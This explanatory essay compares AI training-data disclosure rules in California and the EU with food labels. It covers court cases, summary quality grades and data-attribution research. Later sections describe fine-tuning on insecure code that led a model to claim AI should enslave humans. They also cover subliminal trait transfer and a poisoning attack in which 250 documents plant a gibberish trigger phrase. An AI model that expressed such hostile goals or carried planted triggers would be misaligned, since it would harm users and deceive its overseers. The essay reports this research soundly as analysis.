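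A newspaper that does not find its address on the list still cannot tell whether the developer used its articles. Its site could be one of the 1.8 million below the cut-off, or the developer could have obtained the articles from a public collection such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. The form requires developers to name such collections but not to list the sites in them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular site.

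The amounts are even vaguer. For text, the middle range on the form runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. An equally wide range on a cereal box would be "sugar: between 1 milligram and 10 grams". The developer does not have to give the mix of sources either. It must name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type it used. If a developer uses 5 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset of 100 billion tokens, equal to about 750,000 long books, is only 2 per cent of the total, so a general description is enough.

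When a developer has licensed material from its owners, the form requires it only to confirm this and name the type of content. The Commission reasons that the owners already know about the agreement because they signed it. Other readers, however, cannot find out how much of the journalism a chatbot learned from was paid for and how much was copied.

### What developers have published

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions in their first summaries under California's law and left out details of particular datasets. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary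 for its chatbot Grok uses similarly broad groups.

A reader who knew nothing about chatbots would learn from OpenAI's list, for example, that users' conversations can become training data. The newspaper already suspected that its archive might be part of the "public material" and would learn nothing more from the list.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched developers' websites, model pages and technical papers in January 2026 for summaries published under the EU rule. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

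They scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether the developer gave a contact address or named its public datasets. Each point earned a full mark, half a mark or nothing, and important points counted for more. Transparency covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covered whether people could find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
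|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft's document left out the part on user data. When answering whether it had trained the model on public data, the company wrote: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This doesn't answer the question, just as a statement that a food complies with the law doesn't tell a buyer whether it contains nuts. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its EU summary, so it may not have meant it as one.

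The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Nobody outside the companies could check whether the answers were true. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires little information about such data. The researchers did not send the documents to copyright holders or anyone else who might try to use them, so the usefulness grades are the researchers' own judgement.

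The missing summaries from the six big companies are weaker evidence of noncompliance than they seem. The search took place seven months before anyone could be fined, and companies still have time to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were working out what the rule required. But several of the companies had released new models since the duty began, and tiny teams had managed to fill in the form. The search was also laborious because the EU keeps no central register of summaries, whereas a Nutrition Facts panel is always on the package.

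### "Natural flavors"

Food companies can be vague too. In the United States, they may list a mixture of dozens of substances as "natural flavors" or "spices". "Natural" means only that the flavouring came from a plant, an animal or fermentation. The rule allowing these terms protects recipes, since a rival could learn a lot from a complete list.

The rule has an exception for major allergens, which can put a customer in hospital. If a natural flavouring contains milk protein, for example, the label must state that the food contains milk. The company can still keep most of its flavour recipe secret.

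An AI developer can describe its training data as "publicly available data" without naming the sources, much as a soup maker can list "natural flavors" without naming the ingredients in them. But the soup maker must still declare any major allergens those flavors contain. The closest equivalent for AI is California's requirement that developers state whether their training data include personal information or copyrighted material. For any model trained on a large part of the web, the accurate answer to both is yes, so the answers don't help anyone choose between such models.

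Under a rule called Generally Recognized as Safe, or GRAS, food companies can also skip the government's review of an additive if qualified experts consider it safe. A company can ask the FDA to agree or rely on its own panel of scientists, in which case the FDA may never learn of the ingredient. On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed to make companies submit data on ingredients they have cleared themselves, as Zimmerman reported in *FDA lays out plan to close ingredients 'loophole' targeted by RFK Jr*. Ingredients could still go on sale without the FDA's approval.

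The proposal would give officials a file to examine if something went wrong, and AI regulators could do the same. A developer could give the regulator a full list of its datasets in confidence and publish a shorter one. The AI Act partly does this by requiring developers to keep technical documents that the AI Office can request. AB 2013 has no such requirement, so California officials start with the same few paragraphs the public sees.

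### Which disclosure for which purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that lawmakers often want more from training data summaries than they can provide. They divide data disclosures into two levels. At the first, the developer may describe the data's contents, such as their size, sources and any personal information, or the supply chain, such as who collected the data, under what licence, and what the labellers earned.

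At the second level, outsiders get access to the data. The narrowest kind of access is a lookup, in which someone submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data. A developer could also release a sample, or the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues then work out the least disclosure that would serve each purpose. Some of their pairings appear below, beside what the summaries in California and the EU provide:

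| Purpose | Least disclosure needed | In the required summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product that doesn't use personal data | Description of the contents | Partly |
| Checking that the developer licensed its data | Description of the supply chain | Only in outline |
| Finding out whether the data include one's own name or likeness | Lookup | No |
| Protecting a copyrighted work | Lookup | No |
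| Checking whether a test's questions were in the data | Lookup | No |
| Judging whether the data represent a whole population | Sample or full dataset | No |
| Avoiding products that rely on badly paid labelling work | Description that covers workers and their pay | No |

They call this mismatch between what lawmakers want and what the law requires the *specification gap*. The French newspaper wants a lookup where it could paste in an article and get an answer. A longer description would not help it much.

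However, a lookup would cost money to run and could expose how a developer prepares its data. It would also need a definition of "in the training data". The newspaper's flood story might appear there in full, in a shortened version on another site, or in English translation. A strict lookup would miss the shortened and translated versions, and a loose one might match any article about a flood.

### Testing the model instead

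Testing a model for its training data is harder than testing a soup for sodium, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. If a newspaper gives a chatbot the first half of an old article and the chatbot continues it differently, the newspaper still can't tell whether the model was trained on the article.

If the chatbot completes the article word for word, the newspaper has good evidence, but not proof, because the model may have learned the text from a website that copied it. Shen and colleagues also describe research by Liu and others in which models reproduced passages that did not appear word for word in the training data, by putting them together from fragments.

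A simplified example shows how this could happen. Auditors often define a match as a shared run of consecutive words, say seven. Suppose a dataset contains seven copies of a sentence, each with every seventh word wrong, starting at a different word in each copy. No copy shares a run of seven words with the original, so the auditor's search finds no match. But at every position six of the seven copies have the right word, so a model trained to predict the next word will probably learn the original sentence. The developer could truthfully state that, by the auditor's definition, the sentence was not in its data, even though the model can reproduce it.

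An expert can check some claims with statistics. If a developer says it trained on a certain dataset, the expert can test whether the model predicts that text better than similar text it never saw. Unusually good predictions suggest that the claim is true. Finding undisclosed data is much harder, because the expert has to know what to test for. A food laboratory looking for undeclared allergens has only nine to test for, but undisclosed training data could come from anywhere on the internet.

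Testing a model cannot verify claims about whether the people whose photographs are in the data gave their consent, or about what the people who labelled the photographs earned. For these, Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers, data suppliers and customers who know that a claim is false.

Courts can sometimes find out more, because a judge can order a company to hand over evidence. In a copyright case over the data behind Meta's AI, the company identified nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used in training. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me". He based this on common sense, not on a test of the model. He could question the number because Meta had disclosed one, which a summary listing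 only "magazines" as a source would not do.

### What a false or missing summary costs

Shen and colleagues use the term *enforcement gap* for the lack of means to make developers publish accurate summaries, and they think it is worse in California than in Europe. In Europe a developer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, the same maximum as for an unlabelled deepfake. But the AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, not whether it used particular works.

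AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The most likely route to enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general can use to seek up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor the summaries, according to Popular AI. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they cannot collect the penalties. An author whose novel is in the data would have to show that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose the novel, and losses caused by its use in training would not be enough.

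Honest disclosure can be expensive, because a developer that admits to training on pirated books gives their authors evidence for a copyright suit. Even if a court counted every day of a missing summary as a separate violation, a year of silence would cost $912,500 (365 × $2,500), far less than a large copyright case. A food company rarely faces this choice, since the ingredients it lists, such as sugar, are usually legal. Some AI developers don't know whether their training data is legal, because American courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use.

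### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Even a legislature that wanted a full list of training data would face legal limits. The works in a dataset belong to other people, and many contain personal details, so publishing the whole dataset could violate the copyright and privacy rights that the summary is meant to help people protect. Yoo (2024) adds in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that the US Constitution protects trade secrets as property. The Supreme Court has held that the government may owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets the company gave it.

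The EU designed its template to protect trade secrets, so it requires detail about public datasets and little about private ones. California's law has no trade secret exemption, and in December 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued to stop the state from enforcing it. The company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

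The company argues more broadly that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. American courts judge such rules by tests of varying strictness. The easiest test to pass applies to rules that require plain facts about a product, such as the sodium in a soup. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the state must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not go much further than it needs to. Under *strict scrutiny*, it must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and fits that interest very closely, and few rules pass. California argues for the easiest test and xAI for strict scrutiny.

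On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge went on. He treated the training-data summaries it requires as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI was unlikely to win. He wrote that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

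The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that California had put forward only one interest, "consumer curiosity", and that this was not enough to justify the law. The state replied that people can use the summaries to compare systems and see where their biases might come from. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still publish summaries.

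A ruling in the same month on California's climate reporting rules may hint at the outcome. Business groups had challenged those rules under the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and on financial risk from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the judges take a similar view of training data, their decision may depend on whether they see the summary as facts about the developer's own operations. Most of the twelve topics are such facts, including dates, sources and whether the developer paid.

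Legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine AI transparency laws across the country, not just those about training data, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

The trade secret argument is weak against the summaries that companies have published so far, because a rival cannot learn much from knowing that OpenAI uses public material and partnerships. The argument would be much stronger against a ranked list of datasets with their sizes, which a real ingredient list would need. Lawmakers who want more useful summaries should therefore expect stronger objections.

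### Who can use a summary now

Even a vague summary can help copyright holders a little. An illustrator who wonders whether Grok was trained on her drawing learns the name of a source and the collection period. If the developer stopped collecting data in 2024, a drawing she first published in 2025 cannot be in the training data. If the dates fit and the source is a site where she posts her work, she has a reason to ask questions or talk to a lawyer. The Commission had this kind of use in mind when it wrote that the EU summary should help people exercise their rights.

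The privacy case for disclosure is stronger, because someone who learns that a company trains on its users' conversations can change a setting, stop typing in medical details or switch to another provider. EU developers must state whether they trained on what users typed into their chatbots, and whether they used data from their other services, such as email or social media.

Switching providers only helps consumers if the providers differ. Most large models learn from as much of the web as their developers can collect, so someone who objects to this practice may not find a good chatbot made without it. This is part of what Shen and colleagues call the *impact gap*, the distance between publishing information and changing what companies do. They doubt that many consumers would read a full account of a model's data, so they suggest writing the summaries for journalists, academics and non-profit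 groups, who can explain them to everyone else. The letter grades that Blankvoort and colleagues gave are an early example of such an explanation, similar to the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows.

Researchers may gain the most from disclosure of training data. A group of AI researchers and advocacy organisations told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material, personal information and benchmark contamination, as MLex reported in *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the questions and answers from a standard test of its capabilities. The model may then score well by recalling the answers.

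A researcher who suspects that a model was trained on test questions needs to search the training data for them. She can't do that if the developer says only that it used "publicly available data." Hugging Face names the main public datasets behind SmolLM3, so she can download and search those.

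## Why ingredients do not predict what a learned system does

If the researcher who downloaded SmolLM3's public datasets could get everything its developer used, she could search it for test questions, copyrighted novels and people's home addresses. But she still couldn't work out how often the model mistranslates Arabic or makes up a quotation. A shopper can work out quite a lot about a can of soup from a much shorter list, because soup has several properties that a learned system lacks.

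### Salt in a soup

An ingredient list helps people predict what a product will do if five conditions hold:

1. People can name the items that went into it.
2. Every unit has the same recipe.
3. Scientists know what each item does, whatever else is in the recipe.
4. The effect changes with the amount in a known way.
5. Someone can find the item in the finished product.

Salt in canned soup meets all five conditions. It is one substance with one name, and every can from a production line holds about the same amount. It supplies sodium, which tends to raise blood pressure whether it comes from soup, bread or cheese. The more sodium people eat, the larger the effect, and a laboratory can measure the sodium in the finished soup.

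Table salt is about 39 per cent sodium by weight. A shopper who learns that a bowl of soup contains 1.5 grams of salt can therefore do a sum:

1.5 g × 0.39 = 0.585 g, or 585 mg of sodium

One bowl of the soup has 25 per cent of the 2,300-milligram Daily Value for sodium. A second bowl takes her to 51 per cent, and two slices of bread with 150 milligrams each add another 13 per cent. She could not work out the amount of salt from the ingredient list alone, but once she has it, nothing else in the soup changes the answer much.

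### Almonds and grapefruit

Food in general meets the conditions only partly. In 2012, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture measured how many calories adults absorbed from whole almonds. A 28-gram serving supplied 129 calories, about a quarter fewer than the 170 that the standard calculation gives, because much of the fat stays inside cells that chewing does not break. A later study found that the calculation was about right for almond butter. The ingredient list for both products is "almonds", so the effect of the ingredient depends on how the factory processed it.

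Ingredients also affect one another. Vitamin C helps the body absorb iron from lentils, and tea hinders it. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down certain medicines, including the cholesterol drug simvastatin, so a normal dose can act like a much larger one. Canadian researchers discovered this kind of interaction by accident in the late 1980s, after using the juice to hide the taste of alcohol in a drug trial. These interactions are few enough for a pharmacist to learn, and most shoppers can still track their sodium by adding up the amounts on labels.

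### Three billion items

A useful ingredient list needs names for its items. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so it could print a complete ingredient list for them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading one document title per second, without sleeping, would take about a hundred years.

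A developer has to group training documents to make the ingredient list readable, and the name of a group can hide what is in it. Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a language model, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Its developers trained it on English documents, a few of which contained short French phrases, such as quoted sayings. Researchers later found that they could get the model to produce basic French. "English web pages" would have been a fair name for the data, but someone reading that name on the list would have predicted no French.

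Documents in the same group can also have opposite effects on a model, whereas sacks of flour differ only a little. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns that broad categories can hide these opposing effects. If half of a collection of forum posts makes a model better at arithmetic and the other half makes it worse, the collection may appear to have no effect, and a developer who added more of only one half would get an unexpected result.

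### Two replies from one model

Once a developer has frozen the weights, everybody who uses the model gets the same ones, so it might seem that every unit has the same recipe. But people use the replies, and a reply depends on much more than the weights. Suppose that on the day of the flood the French newspaper and a travel website both use the same chatbot:

| What goes into the reply | The newspaper's draft | The travel site's answer |
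|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same | The same |
| The company's hidden instructions | Use a neutral news style and attribute every claim | Be brief and cheerful, and suggest other destinations |
| Documents supplied | Eight interview transcripts | A list of hotels |
| Tools | None | A live weather search |
| Chance | One of many possible wordings | One of many possible wordings |

The newspaper's reply might include a witness's estimate of the water level, and the travel site's might include a rain forecast issued after the developer collected the training data. A list of that data would not help a reader predict either one.

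Even with identical inputs, replies differ because the program picks each word by chance from a set of probabilities. If a reply has 50 places where the most likely word has a 90 per cent probability, the chance that the program picks that word every time is about half of one per cent (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times). Most of these differences are harmless, but some change the meaning, since "the river may rise" and "the river will rise" can both be likely ways to continue the same sentence. A developer can remove most of this variation by making the program always pick the most likely word, though few chatbots work that way.

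A model's weights depend on more than its training data. Matlin and colleagues explain that the value of a document depends on what the model has already learned. A document that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, and other material becomes useful only after the model has learned something simpler. Two developers who train on the same documents in a different order could therefore end up with different models.

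Developers can also train a model to do different things with the same documents. In one of their methods, Rathi and Radford left medical words in the training text, so the model still read them as context, but did not reward it for predicting them. The method is meant to keep the model from learning medicine, yet the ingredient list would be the same with or without it.

### Insecure code and a favourite animal

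Adding up the salt in a food's ingredients works because sodium has the same effect in any recipe. Developers cannot assume the same of training data, and the clearest evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice. On a set of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful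 or hostile. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the training with the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. The broad effect did not appear, although a list of the training data would show 6,000 samples of insecure code in both cases. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers, which is bad when a programmer hides a flaw from a customer but not when the customer asked for one.

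Other groups have reproduced the broad effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. It has appeared in several families of models, usually more strongly in the larger ones. Most of this training data came from other AI models, so it is less clear how often ordinary human writing would have the same effect. The researchers caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in use. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers counted only those it also rated as coherent.

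Sometimes training data looks harmless but still changes how a model behaves. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the "teacher", hidden instructions to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. Software removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, so an inspector would have found no mention of cats in the data. They then fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the remaining answers, and it became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect *subliminal learning*.

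Betley and colleagues found something similar with a teacher model instructed to be evil. Its number sequences often included 666 and 911, which a careful inspector might notice. Student models trained on these sequences sometimes gave hostile answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training examples. Numbers from a teacher with ordinary instructions had almost no such effect.

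Later work has made subliminal learning look much more fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with freely downloadable models. Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned their models with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues varied the size of the add-on. A preference for cats passed most strongly with a small one, while a preference for eagles needed one eight times the size. The effect faded when the add-on was too large or too small, and disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights instead. It never appeared in Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

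The effect also depended on a line of text that users never see. Many chatbots begin every conversation with hidden instructions that give the model a name. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Qwen on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, using instructions that named the model as ChatGPT. They then asked for its favourite animal under three sets of instructions:

| Name in the hidden instructions during the test | Replies that mentioned a wolf |
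|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as in training | 97.9% |
| No instructions | 13.0% |
| Qwen | 0.9% |

Before the training, the figure was 8.9 per cent. All three rows come from the same training data and weights, yet someone who tested the model under the name Qwen would have concluded that it was less interested in wolves than before.

This is partly reassuring, since a developer who trains differently may never see the effect. But Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies. The effect's dependence on training details also makes it harder to predict from a list of ingredients, because the list would have to include the size of the add-on and the wording of the hidden instructions.

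Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm from narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven across questions. Before the fine-tuning began, they could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its internal activity as it read them. The list of new training examples would not have been enough to make this prediction.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

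If you put the same spoonful of salt in a pot of soup 20 times as large, each bowl has a twentieth as much sodium. Many researchers assumed that harmful text in training data would be diluted in the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In every size of model, 250 altered documents were enough to make it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, but 100 were too few. This was true even of the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

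For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The same share of a 400-gram can of soup would be about two-thirds of a milligram. A developer that listed its data by size would put these documents last, and the EU's form would not require it to name them. Tiny amounts of allergens in food matter too, but regulators know which foods contain them, while a developer does not know in advance which 250 documents out of billions will matter.

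Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion weights is small by commercial standards, so the number may differ for subtler changes in bigger models. In a related test, Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The finding is also not a general rule about amounts. Researchers have measured quite different relationships for other kinds of data:

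| Change to the training data | Size of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding altered documents (13 billion weights) | 0.00016% of the text | Gibberish on cue |
| Mixing insecure code with good code in fine-tuning | At least 75% insecure | Broadly harmful answers |
| Removing the documents that tracing linked most closely to toxic language | 10% of documents | Toxicity fell by 10% or less |
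| Removing more of the same documents | 50% of documents | Toxicity fell by 33%, and general language ability got worse |

The insecure-code figure comes from work that Betley and colleagues review. The two toxicity figures come from an experiment by Coalson and colleagues that Matlin and colleagues describe. Coalson and colleagues got far better results when they traced toxicity to particular words instead of whole documents and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2 per cent of the text. Toxic output fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, and the model still wrote fluently.

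The effect of an ingredient also depends on how much computing power the developer has. Developers usually remove low-quality web pages before training because models learn more from good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) argues that this advantage may shrink as computing power grows, until a model does better with the low-quality pages left in. A small developer has limited training time and does better using it on the best text. A large developer may run out of good pages, train on them repeatedly, and then gain more from a new low-quality page than from repeating a good one. The same web page would therefore harm the small developer's model and improve the large developer's.

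### Tracing a sentence to its source

The fifth condition mostly fails for outsiders, who can rarely tell from a model's replies which documents it learned from. In a field called *training data attribution*, researchers who have the training data have developed several ways to trace an output to the documents that influenced it.

The quickest way to trace a model's reply to its training data is to look for matching words. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, which searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data for long, unusual phrases from the model's reply. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the text is sorted beforehand, like words in a dictionary. A user can click on a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle, for example, and read a web page that contains the same phrase.

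This would give the French newspaper the lookup it wants, at least for a developer that opened its data, but it does not show what caused the reply. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat a matching document as the cause of a sentence, or as evidence that the sentence is true. Matching also fails when the words change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, which does not change how the program works. For passages of more than about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace often ranked the true source below other documents.

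To find causes, researchers ask how the model would have behaved without a document. In principle they could remove the document, train the model again and compare:

Effect of a document = (score of the model trained without it) − (score of the model trained with it)

One way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it and check, for example, whether the model becomes less likely to write a particular sentence. Doing this for 3.2 billion documents would take 3.2 billion training runs. It would also miss documents whose effect shows only when they are removed together, such as two copies of the same news story, since removing either one changes nothing. A fully fair division of credit would take a training run for every possible combination of documents, which is more than a million runs for 20 documents.

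Tracing methods estimate the answer from the model's weights instead. Each training document nudges the weights in some direction. Researchers can also calculate which direction would make a given sentence more likely. If the two directions agree, the document probably helped to produce the sentence. Imagine a model with only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge from a weather report | +2 | −1 | 0 |
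| Nudge from a cake recipe | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction that makes "the river rose two metres" more likely | +1 | −1 | +3 |

Multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the products gives the weather report a score of (2 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (0 × 3) = 3, and the cake recipe a score of −1. The weather report made the sentence more likely, and the recipe made it slightly less likely. Real models have billions of weights that affect one another, and correcting for this exactly would take far too much computing, so each method approximates the correction in its own way.

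Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured how much the short cuts matter. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards, and then trained it 400 more times to see what really happened when the data changed. They compared the results with the predictions of four methods for 50 pieces of text. A score of 1 means that a method ranked the outcomes perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance:

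| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few stages and approximates each one | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the finished model and compresses the data to save space | 0.18 |

The result for MAGIC is strong evidence that people can learn what an ingredient did, at least on a small scale. Ilyas and Engstrom, who invented the method, report in *MAGIC* (2025) that it predicts the effect of removing 1 per cent of the training data almost perfectly, but is less accurate at 20 per cent. Quirke and colleagues used it on a model with 7 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on biology. When they removed the tenth of the text that MAGIC rated most influential and retrained the model, its error on biology questions rose 21 times as much as when they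 removed a tenth at random.

But MAGIC takes a lot of computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that it has to go back through the entire training run separately for each output. Explaining a thousand replies would take a thousand passes, although the same paper proposes a way to estimate many at once from fewer. MAGIC also requires copies of the model saved during training, which most companies do not release. Methods that use only the finished model still have to process the training data once or twice more, which, according to *Traceprop* (2026), often takes more computation than the fine-tuning itself. *Traceprop* proposes saving the necessary figures during training, so a company would have to plan for tracing in advance.

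Methods that need less computation also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven models and five kinds of task. Some methods compared small changes to the weights, others the model's internal activity, and others the meaning or wording of the text. Methods of the same type ranked the documents in moderately similar ways. Methods of different types agreed little, and their agreement varied by task. If two food laboratories differed this much over sodium, they would have to find out which one was wrong. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the attribution methods capture different kinds of influence. A company could therefore truthfully report whichever result it preferred.

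Even a correct trace may not look like an explanation. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a tracing method developed at Google. The researchers tested it on a model with 8 billion weights and 160 billion tokens of training text, asking the model for facts such as which country a college is in. An ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer. Many of those passages did not contain the fact, and instead mentioned similar names or the same kind of relationship between a place and a country. The two sets of passages overlapped more as models grew, so they may differ less in today's systems.

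Developers of large models often identify training data that resembles a reply instead of the data that caused it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that shows users the training passages closest in meaning to a reply, because calculating causes was intractable at that scale. These passages can still help a user find background reading. Commercial chatbots also go through several stages of training with different data and goals, and *DebugLM* (2026) reports that tracing becomes unstable under those conditions.

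### Leaving a subject out

The best evidence that a training data list can be informative comes from experiments in which developers removed a whole subject from the data. A person with a peanut allergy reads an ingredient list mainly to check that it contains no peanuts, and for a model too, it may be more useful to disclose what was left out of the training data than what was included.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, software removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the total. The researchers tested the models with questions on related but harmless biology, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. When a model had to rate each possible answer separately,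 the filtered one did no better than guessing. It was not noticeably worse on law, history, common sense and other subjects.

The filtered models were also surprisingly slow to acquire the missing knowledge. Developers often try to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, but a few hundred steps of further training usually restore it. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of training on biology text, more than ten times as many as the alternatives that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

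Rathi and Radford found an even larger effect with medicine, which they chose as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. They removed the medical words from the training text of their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights. The resulting model predicted medical writing only as well as an ordinary model built with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored at about the level of chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger than the ones tested.

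If a list of training data truthfully leaves out a subject, a reader can predict fairly confidently how a model will do on it, but a list that includes the subject gives far less to go on. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on all the biology text and stopped when it could answer about half the questions on a four-choice test, where guessing gets a quarter right. A larger model, or one trained for longer, could have done much better with the same documents. "Biology papers" would be an accurate entry for both models, so a reader could not use it to tell which one did better.

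A label that said only that a subject was absent from the training data would not show how thoroughly it had been removed. Rathi and Radford measured a slowdown of about 7,000-fold when they removed medical words, but only about 30-fold when they removed whole medical documents, because ordinary documents contain stray medical sentences, like the French phrases in GPT-2's English. A developer could write "we removed medical text" in either case. A threshold like the one for gluten-free food would help, but nobody has agreed on one for subjects in training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers' published documents about their models often leave out how much data they filtered. It also lists as an open question whether a model can develop a dangerous ability from data that a filter has approved.

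Knowing what was left out of the training data also seems to tell people more about what a system knows than about how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer can search for medical words, but no particular set of words marks dishonesty or flattery. In the experiment with the cat-loving teacher, the teacher model passed on its preference through data that contained only numbers.

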